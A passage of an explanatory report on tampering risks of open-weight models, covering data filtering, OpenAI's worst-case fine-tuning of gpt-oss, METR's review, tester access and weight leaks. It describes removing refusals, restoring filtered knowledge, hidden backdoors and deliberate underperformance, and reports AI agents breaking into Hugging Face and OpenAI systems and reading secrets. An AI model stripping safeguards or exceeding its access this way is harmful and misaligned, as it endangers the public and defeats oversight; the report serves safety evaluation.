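They then fine-tuned the models on biology papers from the subject they had filtered out. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a rival defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. The other defences probably fail sooner because they hide knowledge that is still in the weights, so a few examples can bring it out, whereas an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject.

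O'Brien and colleagues found clear limits to filtering. The filtered models could answer the dangerous questions when given the relevant passage, as an agent that can search the web might be. They note that a person who can find the passage could also read it without the model. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. Filtering also seems to work poorly against general tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise facts from a small set of documents. The models were small and had no chat training, and the tests used multiple-choice questions. Casper and colleagues add that one attempt at filtering, for gpt-oss, was ineffective, and that nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate knowledge of how to attack computer systems from knowledge of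 how to defend them.

It is also unclear whether 10,000 steps is a serious obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that the computing required would stop an attacker, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs around $50 if the attacker already has suitable data. Getting that data may be harder. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble.

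Maiwald and colleagues trained models that predict the properties of proteins, leaving the proteins of viruses out of the training data. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, especially the larger models, and had little effect on other tasks. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins, which were easy to get from a public database, then restored almost all of the lost ability. Fine-tuning the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, cost about $80 in computing.

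Researchers are looking for ways to make filtered knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical texts out of the pretraining data, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. At regular intervals during training, they also used some of the removed texts to make the model worse at predicting medical writing. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much, but still only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. These figures are not comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues scored its answers to exam questions.

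A developer must also decide what data to filter out before pretraining begins, and Casper and colleagues warn that a faulty filter may be discovered only at the end of a long training run. If tampering tests in the last weeks before release show that a model contains too much dangerous knowledge, the developer would have to retrain it from scratch to use filtered data. The alternatives are to add one of the quicker defences, which have mostly failed under independent testing, or to keep the weights private.

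## How is a worst-case fine-tuning study done, and what did OpenAI's show?

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know how dangerous the model could become if someone alters it. The most direct way to find out is malicious fine-tuning (MFT), in which the developer trains a copy to be as harmful as possible. Most tampering tests check whether an attacker can restore behaviour or knowledge that a safeguard has suppressed. In MFT, the developer also tries to add skills the model didn't have.

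OpenAI did a worst-case fine-tuning study of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains why OpenAI wanted more than the usual safety scores. Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests, but a determined attacker would alter the model first.

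### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

A worst-case study has to limit the attacker's resources, because an attacker with unlimited money and talent could build a dangerous model without anyone else's weights. Wallace and colleagues imagined a team that knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. It also has good software for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that has a model attempt a task many times and strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. The team can't produce a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but it can add a lot of training to an existing one.

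According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $4 million, which is also a seven-figure sum, so money alone doesn't separate the imagined team from one that could train a model from scratch. The imagined team mainly lacks the data, the experience and the budget for all the experiments that come before a successful run.

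OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The researchers left out self-improvement because they thought gpt-oss was far from the danger level and that some extra training was unlikely to change this. They used a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models. Its abilities were similar to those of the released version.

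### Removing refusals and teaching biology

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The drop in refusals greatly raised its score on long-form questions about biological threats, where the released model scored about 0% because it always refused.

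They then trained the model on biology. They taught it to search the web while reasoning because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing raised scores on biological risk tests. The training data included public and in-house biology questions. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest from expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers used o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, to insert errors into existing procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. They think assembling some of this data takes more expertise than a novice has, so the results probably overstate what a novice could achieve.

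The table shows how the fine-tuned copy did on OpenAI's four main biology tests. The other open-weight models are DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The researchers used a version of o3 without refusals.

| What the test covers | Expert baseline | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Better | Worse | About level with all three |
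| Practical know-how that experts rarely write down | 80% | Worse | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Worse | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Worse | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

Some of the expert baselines are harder to beat than others. The 80% for practical know-how combines the experts' answers, and the model beat the 63% that marks a strong individual expert. But on published procedures it scored below even the median expert's 42%. The copy could answer difficult written questions about biology but was poor at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI relied heavily on this weakness when it judged that the model was not yet too dangerous.

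Most of the improvement over the released model came from removing refusals and adding browsing. The researchers also had the model answer each question several times and kept the most common answer, but this brought no further gain.

OpenAI then ran four more biology tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of new biotechnology. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio also used design tasks, agentic tasks and manual red-teaming. OpenAI concludes that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1, but below o3 in reliability and depth.

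OpenAI had filtered the training data for gpt-oss, including cutting several biology datasets by about half. In a side experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o4-mini that had its refusals removed and had been trained without that cut. They found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict, and suggest that attackers might therefore gain little by putting biology texts back. This inference is shaky, because gpt-oss still trained on the other half of those datasets, and the researchers also list restoring the filtered documents among the things that might make the model more dangerous.

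### Teaching the model to hack

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text, often by breaking into a deliberately flawed program. They trained the model on 264 challenges that were rated high-school or college level or had no rating, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model had a command line with standard security tools and a web browser that blocked sites containing solutions.

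The training achieved very little. The fine-tuned copy did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the copy was still 3 percentage points behind o3. OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to carry out several steps in sequence. Every model scored 0% on these without hints, including o3. (The two OpenAI documents disagree about what happened with hints. The paper implies that models had some success, while the model card reports none.)

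Wallace and colleagues offer several reasons for the small gain. There were no refusals to remove because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. The fine-tuned copy didn't use its browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it progress only 4% of the time. Most failures had little to do with security. The model mismanaged time limits, gave up on promising approaches, or guessed. The researchers also tried training it to imitate successful runs by a stronger model and having it choose among several possible next steps, but no such method added more than four points.

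A real attacker can keep trying, so the researchers estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Their answer was 367. They fitted this curve to the scores they had:

*share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)*

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail in the same way. If *α* is 1, every attempt is independent. In an invented example, a model with a 7% chance per attempt would then need about 20 attempts to reach a 75% chance of at least one success. If *α* is 0.5, 16 attempts are equivalent to only four independent ones and give about a 25% chance, and reaching 75% takes roughly 367 attempts.

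The estimate of 367 attempts is rough. OpenAI normally makes 16 attempts at each challenge, so 367 is probably far beyond the range of the data. The formula also assumes that the model will eventually solve every challenge, and if some are too hard for it, the true number is higher. A well-funded group searching public code for flaws could afford 367 attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

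### What OpenAI decided

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned copies did not reach the level the company calls "High" in either area. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

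In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the abstract of the conference version, which has the same title, they leave out the decision and say the results led them to believe the "net new harm" is limited. The study therefore supports two claims, that gpt-oss stays below a fixed danger level and that it adds little harm beyond existing open models, with better evidence for the second.

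### How close did the study get to the worst case?

The elicitation gap is the difference between the best performance that testers have drawn out of a model and the best that anyone could. Fine-tuning narrows the gap, but testers can't show that they have closed it. The effect on a comparison between two models can be written like this:

*G − R = measured difference + g − r*

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open models, and it ran the rivals without browsing in most of its own biology tests. The tests therefore probably missed more of what the rivals could do than of what gpt-oss could do, so the measured difference probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds. Fine-tuning the rivals was possible. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), researchers trained three Qwen3 models on 486 successful runs from 274 capture-the-flag challenges, about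 as many challenges as OpenAI used.

The uneven comparison strengthens OpenAI's claim about rival models, but not its claim that gpt-oss stays below High. Anything the tests missed weakens that second claim, and they may have missed a good deal. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small. The cyber set had many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools and manage its work, were also simple, and a better one might prevent failures such as giving up too early. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on models trained for cybersecurity, says that skill at capture-the-flag challenges depends heavily on how the developer does the later training. One disappointing attempt is therefore fairly weak evidence that a different one would also fail.

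OpenAI's argument also depends on its judgment that o3 was below High, which implies that a weaker model should be too. But the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's four tests, and o3 may not have been far below High. In July 2025, OpenAI had already treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The evaluation group METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, noted that o3 had beaten experts on three of four biology tests and that OpenAI hasn't published its threshold for High.

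No outside team appears to have published a full repetition of OpenAI's study on gpt-oss-120b, which is mostly why OpenAI's estimate of how dangerous the model could be made remains unchallenged. Outsiders quickly showed that they could do the easier part, removing refusals, on open models in general. Zhao and Dong (2025), in *Jinx*, released versions of popular open-weight models that never refuse, in the same month as OpenAI's study. The harder part, adding dangerous skill, takes money and specialist data, and anyone who succeeded might well keep quiet about it.

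Even an accurate estimate can go out of date. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) shows that open models can gain harmful capabilities when trained on a stronger hosted model's answers. As hosted models improve, attackers can use them to make an old open model more capable than its developer could have made it at release.

The standard of comparison has changed as well. In 2025, neither o3 nor the fine-tuned gpt-oss matched experts at finding errors in published laboratory procedures. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* lists scores between 77.5% and 93.7% for four newer hosted models on ProtocolQA, a test from the same source, although Meta may have used an easier version. A developer repeating OpenAI's study today would need harder tests, and showing that its model was weaker than o3 would offer little reassurance.

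### Marginal risk and absolute risk

OpenAI's claim about rivals concerns marginal risk, which is what a model could help an attacker do beyond what other models already make possible. Absolute risk is everything the model could help an attacker do, whether or not other models could help too. Marginal risk can change even when the model doesn't. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during testing, and OpenAI found that both were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology, so the marginal risk of gpt-oss had fallen.

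Small steps can add up. Suppose a test measures how much a model helps with a dangerous task, and the best open-weight model scores 40. Every developer agrees to release a model only if it beats the best available one by no more than 3 points. After seven releases, the best score could be 61 without anyone breaking the rule, although the rule would have forbidden a single jump from 40 to 61. If the developers had also set an absolute limit of 50, it would have blocked the fourth release, which would have scored 52.

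Noisy tests make the problem worse. Some of OpenAI's results had margins of error several points wide, so a real increase of 3 points could easily look like no increase. To guard against such gradual increases, Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

The two measures can give very different results, as they did in Reflection AI's assessment of Beam. On SecureBio's test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open-weight models. GLM-5.2 scored 60.7%, so Beam added almost nothing by this measure, and Reflection AI rated its biological risk "Limited". But the reference score for human experts is 31%, and all 13 models scored well above that, including the ordinary gpt-oss-120b. A developer who treated expert performance on this test as an absolute limit could not have released any of them.

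A model with high scores may still not help a novice much. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a science background five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero. The Kimi K3 group had the higher average, 6.6 against 0.4, but one person accounted for about 85% of its total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The trial was too small to rank the two models and involved no laboratory work. We can also learn little from it about the skilled team in OpenAI's study, which would retrain the model before using it. Still, the trial measures help to a novice more directly than any of the question sets.

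Test scores also don't measure how much a model costs to run and retrain. Gpt-oss-120b fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, while DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger. If two models score the same, more people will be able to misuse the one that is much cheaper. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the factors they did not compare.

Marginal risk is a reasonable standard for a model when several others have already passed a danger level, but not for the first model to pass it. Developers therefore also need an absolute limit, set far enough below the danger level to allow for whatever their tests have missed.

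### What the study could not repair

Malicious fine-tuning (MFT) estimates how much damage a model could do if its safeguards failed, but it doesn't make those safeguards less likely to fail. OpenAI kept its harmful copies private and released the ordinary gpt-oss. A similarly capable team could remove the released model's refusals, as OpenAI did in its private copies.

A developer that tests a hosted model with its safeguards removed can also repair those safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on several versions of a hosted OpenAI model, including one without biological safeguards. Another version, with only the outside filters switched off, rarely refused to help with a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. An open-weight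 developer could make the same repair before release, but it would last only until someone fine-tuned the model.

Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace. They called for ways to stop people from tuning a model towards harmful tasks, but *A Few Steps Further* (2026) reports that such defences erode as the attacker continues training. Wallace and colleagues also suggested investing in protection outside the model, so that society can better withstand biological and cyber threats even when an attacker has a capable model.

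## What do outside testers add, and is it safe to give them the weights?

OpenAI designed the attack on gpt-oss, carried it out and judged the results itself. A company testing its own model wants to release it, and its staff may all overlook the same thing. Outside testers have less at stake and bring different methods, but what they can find depends on what the developer lets them see and do. The most revealing tests require access to the weights, and anyone who has a copy can leak it.

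### What each level of access lets testers find

Some outside reviewers see only the developer's test plan and results. They can notice a missing test, an unfair comparison or an unrealistic assumption about attackers, but they can't look for jailbreaks and have to trust that the results are complete. Sometimes the developer gives only an assurance about its results instead of sharing them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions an evaluation in which OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones.

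A hosted test version lets outsiders send the model requests before the public can, so they can find jailbreaks and obvious dangerous abilities. They learn much more if the developer switches off the filters outside the model, shows the model's written reasoning and supplies a refusal-suppressed variant, a copy that no longer refuses. Testers can then tell whether the model is unable to do something or only refuses to. They can still try only a small fraction of possible inputs, so they are unlikely to find a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

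With a fine-tuning interface, testers upload training examples, the developer's machines train a copy of the model on them, and the testers query that copy. They can measure how much harmful training the safeguards withstand and bring out abilities that prompting alone doesn't reveal. This works only if the developer doesn't filter the examples. Some interfaces also report the probability that the model assigned to each word, which helps with rare failures. If a model has a 0.1% chance of giving a particular harmful answer, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With the word probabilities, the tester can calculate that 0.1% directly.

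With full access to the weights, testers can do all of this and run every tampering attack described earlier. They can also choose their own training method, whereas an interface usually lets them choose only the training examples. They can look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming on a test, which may not be clear from its answers alone.

Few outside testers can examine a model's internals before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes such access as "highly limited", and developers decide whether outsiders can even query a model. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full white-box testing on a closed model. Most of the evidence that such testing works comes from open models, which researchers could download after release.

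If an open-weight developer gives its testers only a hosted version, attackers will have better access on release day than the testers ever had. Charnock and colleagues therefore consider fine-tuning access especially valuable for models that users can modify. Tse and colleagues go further and call for audits with full access to the weights and internal states.

Testers also need time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, testers can't rerun tests that went wrong or design new methods, so they usually rely on existing ones. Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period, since reading a probability directly is quicker than estimating it from thousands of answers.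 Extra time is less effective at making up for limited access, because a tester could spend months sending prompts to a model without ever typing the trigger for a backdoor.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss study

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI sought outside comments on its worst-case fine-tuning study from METR, SecureBio and an individual expert, Daniel Kang. METR's account of its part, published in October 2025, shows in detail what reviewers can achieve with documents alone.

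METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The draft's preliminary results came from o4-mini, a different model to which OpenAI had applied the same method. The reviewers could also question the researchers in a session that OpenAI says lasted an hour. OpenAI ran its experiments on gpt-oss-120b after receiving the reviewers' advice. The advice therefore came early enough to shape the study, but METR had to comment on the method without seeing how it worked on the model that OpenAI was going to release.

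OpenAI also restricted the advice it asked for. Each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and either improve elicitation (the effort to draw out the most a model can do) or add tests. OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. These limits are understandable for a company preparing a release, but they would rule out anything slow, such as a laboratory trial with novices.

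METR made 17 recommendations: seven about elicitation, six for further tests, three requests for information and one for a mitigation. It marked six of the 17 as urgent.

| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, the test on errors in published laboratory procedures | Corrected faults that had inflated scores, and retested every model |
| Fine-tune the model on biology data that is more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors |
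| Show how scores in biology and cybersecurity rise with repeated attempts | Published such a graph for one test, by METR's count |
| State the attacker's assumed computing power, skill and data | Described the imagined attacker in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability, before and after fine-tuning | Added results for a copy with only its refusals removed |
| Give clear criteria for rating a model High | Explained its use of ProtocolQA, but did not publish the criteria |

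OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR agrees if the last item in the table counts, but considers that item only partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations on elicitation, but only two of the six on new tests. It did not adopt the one mitigation, which METR had suggested under an earlier version of the guidelines that also allowed advice on mitigations. The review therefore dealt mainly with how OpenAI measured the danger, and little with how to make the model safer.

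The changes to ProtocolQA probably mattered most. It was the only one of the four tests on which o3 had not already beaten experts, so it seemed especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. Its faults had made models look more capable than they were, which shows that outside reviewers can correct overestimates of danger as well as find hidden dangers. The reviewers' advice also led OpenAI to write the test on unpublished laboratory procedures, so a model could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. OpenAI's conclusion relied heavily on the model's poor results on these two tests, and would have been much less convincing if OpenAI had used only the original version of ProtocolQA and had not trained the model on similar tasks.

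Across all three reviewers, OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11. It turned down three that reviewers had called urgent. One was to use a stronger scaffold, which picks the best of several attempts, in every test. OpenAI had tried this in places and expected little more from it. Another was to stop using ProtocolQA in risk ratings, because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI thought that dropping it would leave a major gap. The third was to measure how far an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions in its tests, so the comparison would reveal little. That may be true of those questions, but attackers really could combine models in this way, and a better set of questions might have shown how much they would gain. (The totals don't quite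 add up. OpenAI counts 12 urgent recommendations, but METR marked six, and the other reviewers made only five recommendations between them.)

OpenAI and METR never settled their disagreement over criteria. OpenAI listed the recommendation on criteria among those it had implemented, but METR objected that OpenAI had not published what would make a model High, such as which expert scores it would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it uses "a holistic process" that also considers likely threats and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

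Without the thresholds, outsiders can check how carefully OpenAI measured gpt-oss but not whether the result was low enough. A company that keeps its thresholds private could also change them after seeing the result. METR would prefer developers to publish fixed thresholds. As a compromise, it suggests that developers show any updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation.

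The review OpenAI requested from METR did not cover the model's overall abilities, whether its weights should be public, or whether OpenAI's reasons for its thresholds were sound. It also did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a well-funded company that makes the model more dangerous by accident. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. A criminal could download those weights without paying for the training. This is a particular problem with open weights, because the most capable version available may come from someone who meant no harm.

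### Who controls an outside review?

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions. It did remove one passage at OpenAI's request, which readers know only because METR disclosed it. The passage compared the published paper with the earlier draft. It covered OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria, which satisfied METR less than the responses to its other recommendations. OpenAI regards the contents of its drafts as confidential.

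The review was still useful and included public criticism, so the agreement did not silence METR. But OpenAI chose the reviewers, the documents, the permitted subjects and the deadline, and made the final decision on publication. Even if both sides act in good faith, testers who hope for access to the next model may also hesitate to embarrass the company that grants it.

In other industries, the law gives some auditors a right of access, so they don't depend on the goodwill of the company they examine. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) points out that EU law requires audits of very large online platforms and entitles the auditors to see source code and relevant data. Makers of high-risk medical devices also need an outside assessment, which often covers their algorithms and training data.

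METR published its account about two months after gpt-oss was released. By then people had downloaded the model, so the account could help only with decisions about later models. Outside findings on an open-weight model need to reach the developer before release, as METR's did, and the public needs to see them by then too if it is to have any say.

### How have weights leaked?

Developers who give testers the weights risk a leak. The best-known leak is that of LLaMA, a family of four Meta models with up to 65 billion parameters. In February 2023, Meta began offering the weights to researchers approved case by case. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone uploaded the model to the forum 4chan on March 3, a week after Meta started taking requests. The files spread by torrent, which lets users download from each other, so there was no central copy for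 Meta to delete.

CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes a Meta spokesperson saying that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". The statement does not identify the leaker, who could have been an approved researcher or someone who got around the checks. The weights may also have leaked by more than one route. One early downloader, who posts as shawwn (2023), told The Verge that their copy came from Facebook itself, not 4chan.

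This is the known case closest to a leak by testers, because Meta said it shared its models partly so that researchers could help evaluate them. But Meta let approved researchers keep a copy, a much looser arrangement than a short test by a few organisations under contract.

The next leak came from a customer. On about January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model with 70 billion parameters on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People soon suspected it came from the French company Mistral. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The customer had received a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. Mensch commented on the model's page that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand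 the model's removal.

The early exposure of gpt-oss seems to have come from the developer's side. Shortly before the release in August 2025, people shared screenshots of Hugging Face pages with names ending in "gpt-oss-120b" and "gpt-oss-20b". TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* reports that some of the accounts behind the pages belonged to OpenAI staff and that the pages soon disappeared. The screenshots are decent evidence that somebody prepared the pages where the public could see them. They don't show that anyone obtained working weights, and the article doesn't implicate a tester.

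A more serious incident involved a host, Hugging Face. In the 2026 break-in mentioned earlier, OpenAI's AI agents got into part of its production systems and reached internal datasets and credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, and no leak of weights has been confirmed. Even so, a developer who stores an unreleased model in a private repository relies on the host to keep it private.

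Keeping everything in-house is not completely safe either. The same agents got into OpenAI's own internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing. Giving an outside tester the weights therefore adds to a risk that the company already has.

In these cases, the people who explained what happened did not blame an organisation that a developer had hired to test its model. This is only mildly reassuring. Outside testers have rarely held unreleased weights, so they have had few opportunities to leak them. The number of people with copies probably matters more than whether they are researchers, customers or testers. If each of *n* holders has an independent chance *p* of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is:

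*L = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* is 1%, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five testers and 87% with 200 approved researchers. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a programme like Meta's could easily leak even if nearly everyone in it was trustworthy.

### Testing the weights without handing over a copy

Testers need to be able to alter the weights, but they may not need to take them away. The simplest alternative is to work at the developer's offices, on its machines. Tlaie and Farrell prefer this arrangement but think it is not yet feasible. The developer has to screen and supervise visitors, and the testers have to travel and work without their usual equipment. Other industries manage similar visits with escorts and special rooms for reading confidential documents.

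Another possibility is remote execution. The testers send the developer a program, such as one that fine-tunes the model by their own method, and the developer runs it on its own computers and returns the results. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access, because testers can run any process they like on the model without copying its parameters. In principle, it allows all the tampering attacks in the earlier sections.

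The developer still has to stop a program from smuggling out the weights among its results. Because the weights are so large, a daily limit on output can make copying them slow. According to OpenAI, the file for gpt-oss-120b is 60.8 gibibytes, or about 65 gigabytes. If the developer let out at most one gigabyte of results a day, a thief would need more than two months to copy it, much longer than the usual test. The file for gpt-oss-20b is only about 14 gigabytes and would take two weeks, so a smaller model needs a stricter limit.

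Remote execution makes testers less independent. The developer can see what they are trying and could prepare the model for those particular attacks. Some testers want to keep a method secret, as the UK AI Security Institute did with the prompt attack it contributed to the tampering study by Che and colleagues. Testers must also trust that the developer is running their program on the real model.

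Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that even the machine's owner can't normally read, could solve part of this. The developer could load the model into an enclave, the testers could load their attack, and each side would see only the agreed results. Charnock and colleagues regard such tools as promising but not yet reliable on a large scale. Current enclaves require everyone to be online at the same time. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the model, are still inefficient for very large computations.

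If testers do receive a copy, the developer can mark it by making tiny changes to the weights, different for each recipient, so that a leaked file can be traced to whoever received it. Tse and colleagues write that people can remove such watermarks with some effort, but that marking makes anonymous misuse harder and easier to trace. A watermark may encourage a careful organisation to stay careful, but it did not prevent the leak from Mistral's customer, and it cannot help recover a leaked file. Encrypting the weights so that they run only with the developer's permission would offer more control, but nobody has shown that this works for frontier models.

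Ordinary security measures are less ambitious but available now. A developer can give testers accounts that expire automatically, limit each person to the access the job requires and log everything they do. It can also require them to sign a nondisclosure agreement, though METR's experience shows that such agreements may also keep useful information from the public. These measures take staff time, and companies may have few people who know how to set them up. Charnock and colleagues still think frontier companies could already offer fine-tuning and access to probabilities without much danger.

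Giving outside testers the weights should be easier for open-weight developers than for their closed rivals. Closed developers fear that testers will work out a model's design, which they can partly infer from its output probabilities. An open-weight developer is about to publish that design anyway. It may still want to protect its training data and methods, but testers can do most tampering tests without them. As a recent precedent for controlled access, Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before it released the weights in 2026.

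### What does a leak cost if release is planned anyway?

If a model leaks the evening before its release, attackers gain a few hours. A leak two months earlier is more serious, because the developer loses the chance to fix the model for everyone or withhold it. Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* reports that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss several times for further safety testing and refinement. If the weights had leaked before the first delay, the leaked copies would have lacked any improvements OpenAI made afterwards.

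After a leak, honest users could still switch to the official version when it came out. Attackers could remove the refusals from either version, so a leak does the most harm when the tests would have led the developer to filter out dangerous knowledge or withhold the model.

A developer could well cancel a release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff at the two companies are worried about models that nobody outside has used. Both companies mainly sell hosted models, so a leak could release weights that the developer never meant to publish. Roughly this happened to Meta, which had intended LLaMA for approved researchers. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out" while remaining relatively closed to the general public. Mistral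 lost much less from its leak because, by Mensch's account, the model was old and the company had distributed it quite openly.

A developer can compare this danger with the benefit of better testing. Let *c* be the chance that thorough tests would persuade it to hold the model back, and *d* the part of that chance that exists only because testers had copies of the weights. Giving out copies then makes it less likely that a model which should have been held back ends up in circulation if:

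*d > L × c*

If testers with copies have a 12% chance of finding a reason to stop the release, and testers without them have a 10% chance, *d* is 2 percentage points. With a 5% chance of a leak, *L × c* is only 0.6 points, so giving out copies is worth the risk. But if remote execution would find nearly everything that testers with copies could, *d* falls to nearly zero and the risk is no longer worth taking. The calculation also assumes that a dangerous model is no more likely to leak than a harmless one. That is optimistic, because thieves have more reason to want a dangerous model.

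If testers get access early in development, their findings can still change how the developer trains the model, but a leak would do the most damage then. A leak just before release would do little damage, but by then the developer has hardly any time to act on what testers find. The developer can avoid much of this problem by letting testers run tampering tests remotely at an early stage and giving out copies, if at all, only once it has a version it is ready to release.

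If a developer has deliberately trained a copy of the model to be harmful, outsiders should be able to test that copy, as SecureBio did with OpenAI's. But it should stay on the developer's machines even after the ordinary model is public, because it may have had specialist training that a novice could not reproduce.

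## What did the 2025 public contest on gpt-oss-20b achieve?

METR and OpenAI's other reviewers worked privately before gpt-oss came out. On release day, August 5, 2025, OpenAI invited the public to look for flaws through a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Entrants had three weeks to study gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models, which, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2025), can run on most desktops and laptops with 16 GB of memory. But people were already downloading the weights, and OpenAI could not patch those copies if entrants found flaws.

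### Rules, judges and entrants

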